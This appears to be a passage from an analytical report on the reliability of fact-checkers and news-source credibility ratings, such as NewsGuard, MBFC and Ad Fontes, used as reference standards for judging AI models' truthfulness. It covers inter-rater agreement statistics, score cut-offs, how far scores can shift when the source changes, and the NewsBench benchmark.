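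All three chose the same rating for 49.3% of the articles. Only two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers therefore agreed about 63% of the time (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%), almost the same rate as PolitiFact and the *Post* in Lim's study. Kappa for the three was 0.38. The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62. It was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

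None of the fact-checkers could skip a difficult article, so these results cannot be explained by fact-checkers choosing which articles to rate. Selection may still have had a milder effect, because each fact-checker had to decide what an article's central claim was, and two of them may sometimes have rated different claims. The headline figures also do not distinguish disagreements over severity ("false" or "misleading") from disagreements over whether a claim is "false" or "true".

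Another study comes closer to separating them. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues sent recent news articles to a panel of six professional fact-checkers and used the most common rating as the correct answer. The fact-checkers could choose "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine", so they could not disagree about severity. If severity were the main problem, they should have agreed much more than Allen's three did. According to The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), which cites the study's supplementary material, they were unanimous on only 44.6% of 265 articles, with a kappa of 0.42. The Washington Stand belongs to the Family Research Council, a conservative group that had its own dispute with FactCheck.org, so it had an interest in an unflattering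 figure. Unanimity is also harder to reach with four to six raters than with three. But the kappa is only slightly higher than Allen's, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement was about whether an article was true or whether that could be determined.

These fact-checkers had a harder task than most because they typically received articles within two or three days of publication, when other organisations were unlikely to have investigated them. At that stage, the evidence that later settles a claim may not exist yet. An evaluator who wants test questions about new rumours will face the same problem.

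Work on social media posts gives similar results. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied people who ask chatbots on X to verify things and reported 64.0% agreement among human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Wack and Warren cite a later version with 188 posts, on which three hired fact-checkers agreed 59.3% of the time. The experts in *NewsBench* (2026), who reached an alpha of 0.39, differed mostly over how strictly to apply the standard, and this may explain some of the disagreement over posts too.

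Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do the fact-checkers' job. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article. They then formed crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each crowd's average score with the average of the three fact-checkers. When the publisher's name was visible, a crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers, not significantly below the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66.

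The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the other three, and all four had a similar spread of ratings, the fourth's correlation with the average of the three would be 0.62 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.62), or about 0.72. By this measure, 22 laypeople agreed with the average slightly less than one extra professional would. That is still impressive for people who did no research, and the researchers put the cost of a crowd of ten at about $0.90 per article.

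This supports a procedure open to the public, but the result depends on who is in the crowd. Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were. This may be because the fact-checkers lean towards the Democrats, or because the Democrats in this sample judged the articles more accurately. A comparison with the fact-checkers alone cannot show which.

The crowd also did much better on articles that the fact-checkers had agreed about. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 rated the first one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time if they had been split. The crowd had never spoken to the fact-checkers but struggled with the same articles, so the fact-checkers' disagreement must come partly from the articles and not just from their own habits.

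### Which disagreements are large

Fact-checkers choose exactly the same label at surprisingly similar rates across these studies. The table includes a Brazilian study by Lelo (2023), which Altuncu and colleagues summarise. It covered five organisations during the 2022 presidential election and found 142 overlapping fact-checks. The organisations agreed on the verdict in 97 of them.

| Study | What the fact-checkers rated | Same label |
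|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 claims that two outlets had chosen | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 matched claims that two outlets had chosen | 70% |
| Lelo | 142 overlapping fact-checks by five outlets | 68% |
| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles assigned to three people | 63% per pair |
| Renault and colleagues, later version | 188 posts assigned to three people | 59% |

The studies used different scales, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, an evaluator who keeps the fact-checkers' original labels should expect roughly a third of them to change with a different fact-checker. Among claims that two organisations both published on, nearly all of this disagreement is over severity, usually by a single step. Outright contradictions are very rare among these claims, with one in Lee's 692 genuine or unchecked pairs and one possible case in Markowitz's 64 statements. An evaluator who uses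 only clearly true and clearly false verdicts, as Google's researchers did in their main test, avoids most of the disagreement over severity.

Fact-checkers differ by far the most in which claims they select, since about nine claims in ten have a verdict from only one organisation. Selection also limits how widely the reassuring findings about contradictions apply, because claims that two organisations both choose are probably more prominent and easier to settle than the rest. The assigned articles, which nobody could decline, produced more serious disagreement. The 2,977 shared claims in FACTors would allow a much broader comparison than one between two American outlets. Altuncu and colleagues kept the verdicts separate so that others could study the differences, but nobody seems to have published an analysis yet. Even that analysis would cover only claims that several organisations had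 picked. To test the others, researchers would have to take a random sample of one organisation's claims and pay another organisation to check them from scratch, without seeing the original verdicts.

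## How often raters of news outlets disagree

Fact-checkers never check most of what people read. Credibility raters cover more because they give each outlet one score and apply it to everything the outlet publishes. Researchers already use such scores to evaluate AI models. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, used scores from NewsGuard, an American company, to grade the websites that models cited.

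### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's journalists have rated news and information sites since 2018. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria worth a total of 100 points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
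| Separates news from opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

An outlet gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard admits that this can make scores less precise, but says partial credit is not feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. If a criterion does not apply, the outlet gets the points anyway, so a site without advertising earns the full 7.5 points for labelling ads. Analysts ask a publisher for comment before they publish a failing mark, and they explain each decision in a report called a "Nutrition Label".

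NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Five of its nine criteria, worth 75 points, concern credibility, and the other four concern transparency. An outlet that failed the two criteria worth the most points but met the other seven would score 60 and pass. One that published nothing false, reported responsibly and wrote honest headlines, but failed everything else, would score 50 and fail. Real outlets probably seldom fit either pattern, but the score measures both accuracy and transparency.

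### From scores to a list of approved sources

NewsGuard used to mark sites green if they scored 60 or more and red if they scored less. It later replaced the colours with the score itself, which its *Note to Users* called more precise. But a list of approved sources needs a cutoff, and NewsGuard has since set one for its own AI product.

In June 2026, NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that it says answers news questions using only about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard excludes sources that promote provably false claims, are run by a foreign adversary, or score below 60. The first rule can exclude an outlet that publishes falsehoods but still scores 60 or higher.

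The rule about foreign adversaries is based on who runs an outlet, regardless of its score. Sibarium (2026) complained that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources, in an article for the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* titled *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*. The rule lets NewsGuard keep a Chinese state outlet out of the chatbot even if it scores above 60. An evaluator who bought the scores and applied only the cut-off would include that outlet.

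NewsGuard's chatbot is still available, and Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in September, in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, that it had expanded to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK. The company's main page, *Global Leader in Information Reliability*, still says that the chatbot draws only on 12,000 vetted publishers.

NewsGuard shares the chatbot's revenue equally with the publishers the chatbot cites, so the company now decides who can earn money from it when it chooses which publishers to list. Some of these publishers also promote the chatbot to their readers in return for half of the revenue from the resulting subscriptions. NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it does not charge publishers for ratings and that it discloses potential conflicts of interest.

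### Six sets of ratings

The most thorough comparison of raters is *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, by Lin (not the Lin who led the TruthfulQA study), Lasser and colleagues (2023). They collected six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains in total and converted each set to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Set | Basis of the rating | Domains |
|---|---|---|
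| NewsGuard | Nine criteria | 8,178 |
| Lasser and colleagues | Existing lists of problematic sites, combined by researchers | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) | Factual reporting and political bias | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | Sites to which MBFC gives a low credibility rating | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | Articles scored by analysts from the left, right and centre | 283 |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | How much they trusted each site | 60 |

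The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites, even though they use different criteria. This is a reasonable reading of most of the figures, but the six sets are not all independent. The Iffy index comes from MBFC's ratings, and Jana Lasser, whose team compiled one of the other sets, co-wrote the comparison.

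The researchers' choices can also weaken a correlation, as with the Iffy index. The index lists only unreliable sites, so the researchers gave a score of 1 to each of the 10,132 domains it left out. One of these was whatdoesitmean.com, which MBFC scored 0.11 and the fact-checkers scored 0. Some of the lower correlations may therefore result more from this conversion than from disagreement among the experts.

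The choice of sites probably has the opposite effect. A sample that runs from Reuters to the conspiracy site Infowars will produce a fairly high correlation even if the raters disagree a good deal about the outlets in between. An evaluator hardly needs a rater to decide about Reuters or Infowars, so lists of designated sources differ in which of the outlets in between they include.

### Who gets onto the list

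Many researchers have followed NewsGuard in treating a score of 60 as the pass mark. Lin and colleagues applied the equivalent, 0.60, to the other sets. Of the domains that the fact-checkers rated, 80% fell below that mark, compared with only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated.

Much of this gap arises because the two sets cover different domains. The fact-checkers had assessed 20 mainstream outlets, 22 highly partisan sites and 18 fake-news sites, while most of Ad Fontes's 283 domains were of high quality. But the mix of sites cannot explain the whole gap. At a failure rate of 80%, 48 of the 60 sites failed, so even if all 40 partisan and fake-news sites were among them, at least eight mainstream outlets failed too.

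The study's published examples allow a fairer comparison because they include ten domains that both groups rated. The two sets of scores for these domains have a correlation of 0.76, which would normally count as strong agreement. But at a cut-off of 0.60, six domains pass on Ad Fontes's scores and three pass on the fact-checkers'. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today* pass on both. The *Chicago Tribune*, Fox News and Common Dreams, a left-leaning American site, pass only on Ad Fontes's scores. Two raters can therefore rank outlets similarly while one approves twice as many, though ten hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens.

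This table applies the same cut-off to five of the examples and leaves out the Iffy index, which has no scale of its own. A dash means the study gives no score, either because the rater had not assessed the outlet or because NewsGuard limits how many ratings researchers may publish.

| | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser | Admitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 5 of 5 |
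| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 4 of 5 |
| HuffPost | – | 0.83 | – | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 2 of 4 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1 of 5 |

The raters nearly agree about Fox News. All five scores fall between 0.48 and 0.61, and only Ad Fontes puts it above the cut-off, by 0.01. An evaluator could reverse that decision by moving the cut-off slightly. The raters disagree much more about Common Dreams, which gets a fairly good 0.75 from MBFC and a nearly worthless 0.03 from the fact-checkers. No small change to the cut-off would make those two raters' decisions match.

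The 0.60 cutoff was never meant for the other scales, as Lin and colleagues also point out. An evaluator could instead admit the best half of each rater's outlets, but the raters would first have to score the same outlets, because the best half of a set full of fake-news sites is not equivalent to the best half of a set full of newspapers.

### NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index in Italy

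*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compares NewsGuard's and the Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) ratings of the same 31 Italian news sites. GDI scores how likely a site is to expose its readers to disinformation. The paper uses each organisation's own scale, with a pass mark of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for GDI.

| | GDI passes | GDI fails |
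|---|---|---|
| **NewsGuard passes** | 20 | 7 |
| **NewsGuard fails** | 0 | 4 |

NewsGuard and GDI agreed on 24 of the 31 outlets, or 77%, which gives a kappa of about 0.42. All seven disputed outlets passed with NewsGuard and failed with GDI, so an evaluator who switched from NewsGuard to GDI would lose about a quarter of the approved outlets and add none.

Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched the two organisations' criteria to find where their ratings differed. The raters mostly agreed about the journalism itself. They agreed on all 31 outlets for separating news from opinion, on 97% for deceptive headlines, and on 94% for gathering information responsibly. Agreement fell to 52% for correcting errors, 32% for disclosing ownership and financing, and 16% for revealing who is in charge and any conflicts of interest.

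One would expect the reverse, since it should be easier to check whether a site names its owner than whether its reporting is responsible. Part of the reason may be that the criteria do not match exactly. NewsGuard asks whether readers can easily find out who owns a site, while GDI looks for particular written policies. The two assessments also took place at different times, and Pratelli and Petrocchi, who are computer scientists, had helped carry out GDI's. The study covered only 31 outlets from one country, so it cannot establish which explanation is right. It does suggest that some disputes over which outlets belong on a list are about disclosures and written policies rather than the quality of the reporting.

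### What combining ratings can and cannot fix

An evaluator could average the scores of raters who differ, but Lin and colleagues used a more elaborate method. Three of their sources rated sites in several ways, which gave 16 sets of scores in total. Most domains had no score in most of the sets, so the researchers used a program to estimate the missing scores from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between domains as possible.

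This combination accounts for 68% of the variance. If n sets of scores all have the same correlation r with one another, and each set counts equally, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With 16 sets, a share of 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, so it confirms that the scores have a lot in common but adds little to what the correlations already showed.

It may also overstate the agreement between raters. Some of the 16 sets are the average or the minimum of two others, so they are bound to be correlated with them. The fact-checkers rated only 60 of the domains, so the program estimated more than 99% of their scores. The program produced several versions of the completed data, and the researchers chose the one with the highest average correlation. However, the researchers expected the estimates generally to weaken the correlations, and in simulations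 their method recovered missing scores fairly well.

The combined score is still useful. It covers thousands of domains that most raters have never assessed, and it reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks. At a cut-off of 0.60, it admits HuffPost (0.72) and rejects Common Dreams (0.54) and Fox News (0.53). But it cannot remove a mistake that all the raters make, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The reason is clearer if each score is written as a sum:

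score = true quality + shared error + the rater's own error

Averaging cancels out more of the raters' own errors as more raters join, but the shared error remains because it is in every score. Suppose an outlet deserves 0.70, but every rater takes off 0.15 because the outlet is small and has no corrections page. If the raters' own errors are +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03, their scores are 0.63, 0.50 and 0.52. Their own errors cancel exactly, but the outlet still fails because the average is 0.55.

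A shared error can make the ratings look better. If every rater marks down small outlets, both the correlations between raters' scores and the 68% will go up. Lin and colleagues suggest that the differences between outlets may be real because the experts agree on them. The agreement supports this, but less strongly than it would if the raters had worked from separate evidence and different ideas of good journalism.

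Combined ratings can also count the same opinion several times. *Consensus Credibility Scores*, by the non-profit Science Feedback, averages dozens of existing lists to rate 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. One of these lists is MBFC's. Another is the combined score by Lin and colleagues, which includes both MBFC's ratings and the Iffy index derived from them. A mistake by MBFC could therefore enter the average in three ways.

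Science Feedback also uses sources from outside the United States, including blacklists from Italian debunking sites, the Slovak database Konšpirátori.sk, a Czech journalism foundation's grades, and a fact-checking initiative in the western Balkans. Many of these lists name only bad sites, so they can lower an outlet's score but not raise it.

Somebody also had to convert verbal ratings into numbers. An analyst gave the German tabloid *Bild* 0.5 because the French weekly *Courrier International* had described its circulation as more impressive than its quality. Sites on Konšpirátori.sk's grey list get 0.3, while those on the Balkan project's "high risk" list get 0.25. These are sensible guesses, but others could have chosen different numbers, and the score of an outlet that appears on only one list depends entirely on that choice.

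Science Feedback suggests that future versions could give less weight to raters who are often far from the consensus. This would reduce the influence of careless raters, but also that of a lone rater who avoided a mistake the others made.

Adding raters also leaves open the question of who certifies them. According to PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, NewsGuard gives MBFC 100 points out of 100. MBFC relies on fact-checkers affiliated with the IFCN, and Science Feedback gives the IFCN's signatories the maximum score.

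### NewsGuard's stability and the charge of bias

*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard's coverage and scores had been fairly stable since 2022, particularly in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. Slides from a conference talk on the same work, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), put the average time between changes to a score at about two years.

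Even when outlets' scores are stable overall, a list made by applying a cut-off to them can change substantially. According to an online summary of the *Best practices* paper, Lühring and colleagues repeated an earlier study of links that politicians had posted on Twitter, using several versions of NewsGuard's database. With the full 0-to-100 scores, the results hardly changed. With a cut-off at 60, the share of untrustworthy links among Republicans was either 2% to 3% or 8%, depending on the version. The share for the AfD, a far-right German party, roughly doubled in the 2024 version, almost entirely because *Bild*'s website had fallen below 60. Lühring and colleagues recommend using the full scores for this reason. An evaluator who needs a list of approved sources can't avoid a cut-off, but could report how the results change when it moves by a few points.

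Republican politicians and officials have accused NewsGuard of censoring conservative outlets, a dispute that has since involved US government agencies. The study's online summary gives an average score of 26.4 for right-leaning sources and 60.6 for left-leaning ones. According to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), an announcement from the institute where several of the researchers work, an inherent bias against conservatives is unlikely. Lühring attributes the gap to a flood of right-wing American sites that ignore professional editorial practices.

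The researchers checked sources in the US, the UK and Germany by hand and found that NewsGuard's database missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic. The sites it missed did not lean systematically to the left or right. This is direct evidence against the charge that NewsGuard seeks out bad conservative sites and ignores bad liberal ones.

The completeness and stability of NewsGuard's database are weak evidence that NewsGuard scores sites fairly. Judging whether an outlet separates news from opinion probably requires more judgement than most of the other criteria. If analysts unfairly failed every right-leaning outlet on that criterion, the database would be just as complete and stable. The unfair marks would explain at most 12.5 points of the 34-point gap, but they would push an outlet that deserved 70 below the pass mark. Comparing NewsGuard with other raters would reveal the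 bias only if those raters did not share it.

The gap could therefore reflect worse practices among right-leaning outlets, harsher marking of them, or both. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people to judge articles from both sides without knowing which outlet published them. They would also need access to NewsGuard's working methods, but according to the conference slides, the database is "not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

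### Language models as raters

Language models could rate far more outlets than people can. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the home-page text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's on 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They matched less often on the sites it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable.

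The models matched MBFC on more than 90% of the sites that it rated high or low. Of the sites it rated medium, GPT-4o mini classified 75% as unreliable, Llama 3.1 classified 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash classified about half. Lists based on these three models would therefore agree on the obvious cases but differ on many of the others.

Among outlets that NewsGuard had passed, all three models also failed right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The models saw only home pages and could not check a site's record on corrections, so this doesn't show that NewsGuard is too lenient. When they listed the words on a page that had led them to call a site unreliable, "Trump" and "Biden" were among the most common, though a newspaper that covers American politics can hardly avoid either name.

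In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models with publicly available weights to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets by name. The models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. The model in *Brand-as-Memory* correlated with MBFC at 0.88, but across only eight news brands, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

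These numbers are suspiciously high, matching the best agreement between human raters. MBFC publishes its ratings on the web, where models can learn them. One of the three models that Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, mentioned MBFC 88 times in explaining its answers. The researchers could not tell whether the models had assessed the outlets or repeated MBFC's ratings from their training data. If the models repeated the ratings, an evaluator who adds one of them to a panel of raters is partly counting MBFC again.

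Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared MBFC's ratings with surveys of the public. For American outlets, the ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with trust among Democrats and 0.77 among independents, but −0.47 among Republicans, who generally trusted an outlet less the higher MBFC rated it. Public trust does not measure accuracy, so this does not mean that MBFC is wrong. But if an evaluator defends a list of sources by saying that professional raters agree, many Republicans will presumably reply that the raters all share the same mistake, and the correlations between raters cannot rule that out.

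## Whether agreement with chosen sources means accuracy

Comparing two fact-checkers can show how much a model's score could change if an evaluator replaced one with the other. But if both make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and the same is true of two credibility raters.

### How far a score can move when the source changes

Suppose two fact-checkers, A and B, have labelled the same claims and agree on a share a of them. A model judges every claim and earns a point whenever it matches the label. Where A and B agree, the model earns the same points whichever of them is the standard. Where they disagree, on a share 1 − a of the claims, it can earn a point under one standard and miss it under the other. If S_A and S_B are the model's rates of agreement with each fact-checker, then:

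|S_A − S_B| ≤ 1 − a

The score changes by the full amount only if the model agrees with the same fact-checker in every dispute. If the only labels are "true" and "false", and the model agrees with A in a share s of the disputes, its score under A minus its score under B is (1 − a)(2s − 1). A model that agrees with each fact-checker in half the disputes gets the same score under both.

The gap between two models' scores can change by up to 2(1 − a), because one score can rise by 1 − a while the other falls by 1 − a. An evaluator who has the models' answers can find a tighter limit, because a disputed claim doesn't affect the gap if both models answer it the same way. With true-or-false labels, the gap can change by at most twice the share of claims on which the fact-checkers disagree with each other and the models also disagree with each other.

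Lee and colleagues compared Snopes and PolitiFact and found two very different measures of how often the sites disagree. Their ratings differed on 25.8% of the matched claims, even after the researchers merged similar ratings, but the researchers counted only one of these differences as a contradiction.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Disputed claims** | 193 of 749 | 1 of 749 |
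| **Largest change in one model's score** | 25.8 points | 0.13 points |
| **Largest change in the gap between two models** | 51.5 points | 0.27 points |

Before adjustment, a model that matched 80% of Snopes's labels could match anywhere from 54% to 94% of PolitiFact's. It could not match all of PolitiFact's, because to reach 80% it must have matched Snopes on some of the claims on which the two disagreed. Gaps this large between the two scores are unlikely in practice. With true-or-false labels, a model that matched Snopes on 60% of the disputed claims would score only about 5 points lower against PolitiFact.

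Which column applies depends on how the evaluator turns verdicts into labels. An evaluator who sorts verdicts by keyword, without reading the articles, should expect a figure closer to the 25.8 points. One who reads the articles but still counts differences in focus as disputes would have a limit of about 8 points. A test like FactCheckQA, which drops every verdict that is not clearly true or false, should come close to the 0.13 points.

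Dropping verdicts such as "miscaptioned" keeps evaluators from disagreeing about a claim's label, but it can also leave them with different test questions. If Snopes labels a photograph "miscaptioned" and PolitiFact rates the story "false", an evaluator who uses PolitiFact includes the claim in the test, while one who uses Snopes leaves it out.

### Claims that only one source has checked

The limit applies only to claims that both sites have labelled, which made up 6.4% of Snopes's fact-checks and 6.7% of PolitiFact's. An evaluator who switched sites would replace more than 90% of the questions. The model's score could then change by much more than 0.13 points, even if the sites never contradicted each other.

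A different mix of true and false claims is enough to change how models rank. The two models in this table are invented. The mixes count claims rated "true" or "mostly true" as true (28.65% of verdicts at Snopes and 10.95% at PolitiFact) and, for simplicity, all other claims as false.

| | True claims right | False claims right | Accuracy on Snopes's mix | Accuracy on PolitiFact's mix | Balanced accuracy |
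|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 60% | 90% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| **Model Y** | 85% | 82% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

Model Y scores higher on Snopes's mix of true and false claims and Model X scores higher on PolitiFact's, although both sites could be right about every claim. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix, but not for differences in difficulty. If a model judges internet rumours more accurately than politicians' statistics, it will still do better on Snopes's claims.

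The limit of 1 − a also doesn't apply to balanced accuracy. When a fact-checker changes a label, the claim moves between the true and false groups, so the size of each group changes as well as the number of right answers. Suppose A and B label the same 1,000 claims. A calls 100 of them true, while B calls 50 of those true and 50 false. Both call the other 900 false, and a model matches B on every claim.

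| Standard | True claims right | False claims right | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 95% | 75% |
| **B** | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | 100% |

The fact-checkers disagree on 5% of the claims, which moves plain accuracy by 5 points and balanced accuracy by 25. This difference matters for fact-checks because few of the claims they cover are true. If only 75 of the 749 claims shared by Snopes and PolitiFact were true, the one claim on which they contradict each other could move balanced accuracy by about 0.7 points, five times the most it could move plain accuracy.

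### A verdict that PolitiFact withdrew

The same arithmetic works if we compare the source with the truth instead of with fact-checker B. If a source mislabels a share e of the claims, a model's rate of agreement with that source differs from its rate of truthfulness on the same set of claims by at most e. With 2% of the labels wrong, a model that scores 90% is truthful on between 88% and 92% of the claims. That is precise enough for many purposes, but not to determine whether a model that scores 98% is more truthful than one that scores 97%.

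Nobody knows e, the sources' error rate. When two sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so contradictions give a minimum for e. The actual rate could be higher, because two fact-checkers who consult the same experts can make the same mistake.

PolitiFact's coverage of the origin of Covid-19 shows how this can happen. On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, "It is a man-made virus created in the lab." The next day, Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated the claim "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating. Funke argued that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation in a laboratory, citing Anthony Fauci, a WHO spokeswoman, and a group of biologists who had published that conclusion in March.

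On 17 May 2021, PolitiFact added an editor's note and removed the fact-check from its database pending a more thorough review. It explained in the note that Funke's sources had included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated, and that more people now disputed that view. PolitiFact now considered the claim it had checked "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". It kept the original article online below the note.

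Kim and Kertscher (2021) gave the reasoning in a longer report from the same day, *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*. They wrote that most scientists who had studied the virus thought it resembled natural ones, but that manipulation could not be completely ruled out because some highly skilled forms of genetic engineering leave no trace. They found no hard proof of either a natural or a laboratory origin, and called claims of complete certainty on either side unfounded. Three days earlier, 18 prominent biologists had published a letter in *Science* calling for an investigation that took both possibilities seriously.

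PolitiFact withdrew its verdict that nobody had made the virus, but did not replace it with "true". People often describe this as PolitiFact changing its mind about the lab leak, but Yan had claimed that the virus was man-made, and a lab leak could have involved a natural virus. A researcher could have caught one from an animal and carried it to Wuhan, or one could have escaped from a laboratory there. Funke's 2020 article had said that the evidence did not rule out an accidental escape.

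Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether Covid-19 is a man-made virus created in a laboratory. The table shows how three answers would score under the old verdict and the new one. The middle columns use the yes-or-no test by Bashlovkina and colleagues and assume it counts "Pants on Fire" as false. The last two columns use the squared error from the VERITAS test, where −1 means false and +1 means acceptable, and assume that a disputed claim gets a 0.

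| Model's answer | Yes-or-no test, before | Yes-or-no test, after | Squared error, before | Squared error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"No"** | Right | Not counted | 0 | 1 |
| **"Yes"** | Wrong | Not counted | 4 | 1 |
| **"Nobody knows"** | Not counted | Not counted | 1 | 0 |

After the change, "no" stops earning credit in the yes-or-no test but isn't marked wrong. The test discards replies that are neither yes nor no, so a model gets no credit for "nobody knows", the answer that PolitiFact itself reached eight months later. Under squared error, the confident denial goes from a perfect score to a poor one, and the admission of ignorance goes from poor to perfect. These results depend on scoring the revised rating as 0, but another evaluator could reasonably call an unsupported claim misleading and leave it at −1.

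The date in the prompt does not solve the problem, because only the evidence and experts' opinions have changed since September 2020, not whether the virus was man-made. A test set compiled before the withdrawal would still count "no" as correct today unless somebody had rechecked the verdict.

One withdrawn verdict would hardly affect a score based on 14,225 claims. The larger risk is that many verdicts depend on the same experts. If fact-checkers in 30 countries had all asked the same virologists whether the virus could be man-made, they would have made the same mistake, and neither certification nor a count of how often they agreed would have revealed it.

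The withdrawal also doesn't show that "no" was false, and a model that gave that answer may well have been right. Funke mistakenly treated a probable conclusion as certain, and a test with only two labels makes models do the same.

### How NewsBench scores sources and claims

Withdrawn verdicts show that a source can be wrong, but not how often good sourcing and accuracy go together. *NewsBench* offers a more direct comparison because it scores a model's cited sources and its claims separately. Forum AI, co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, launched the benchmark in May 2026.

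Forum AI recruited two tiers of experts. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders (Tier 1) set the standards and settle hard cases. Specialists (Tier 2), such as a political economist at a think tank or an investigative journalist with decades on one beat, apply the standards to individual answers. The company interviewed the senior experts about how they judge political information, wrote guidelines from their replies, and revised them until the specialists' agreement stopped improving. It then built AI judges to apply the guidelines to thousands of answers.

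The source judge classifies each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags media outlets whose editorial independence is compromised by state control, including RT, CGTN, Xinhua and Al Jazeera. It does not flag the BBC, NPR, PBS or Deutsche Welle, because the experts consider them editorially independent despite their state funding. Government websites that publish official records are also exempt. A formula converts the type and the flag into a score from 0 to 100. The average excludes answers that cite no sources.

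The source score therefore measures what kinds of sources a model cites, but the formula does not check whether those sources support the answer. A model could currently earn a high score by citing respectable sources for claims that do not appear in them. Forum AI plans to deduct points for invented sources in future versions.

To assess accuracy, another judge splits each answer into separate checkable claims and searches the web for evidence when needed. The experts' rule is to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and true if the matter is ambiguous. This part of the benchmark has no list of approved sources and relies on an AI judge to weigh the evidence, so it is close to the third position.

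### How far the experts and the judges agreed

The experts agreed much more about sources than about claims. On a test set that nobody had used to write the guidelines, agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on the type of source, 0.69 on the state-control flag and 0.39 on whether a claim held up. Agreement on the flag had been 0.93 on the earlier set, so even a rule with well-known examples was harder to apply to new outlets.

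The alpha of 0.39 for claims makes the experts' agreement look lower than it was, because most of the claims were true. If the experts called about a fifth of the claims false, that alpha means two experts gave the same label to roughly 80% of them.

*NewsBench* attributes most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts applied the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could agree on what governments have said and still disagree about whether that amounts to "most states". The explanation is credible because Forum AI recorded the experts' reasoning as well as their labels. But the scoring uses only two labels, so a disagreement about strictness changes the score as much as a disagreement about facts.

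People can agree more easily on whether a report comes from a think tank than on whether a claim is true. Designated sources are appealing partly because evaluators can measure a model's sourcing much more reliably than its truthfulness. But measuring sourcing helps them judge accuracy only if the two are related.

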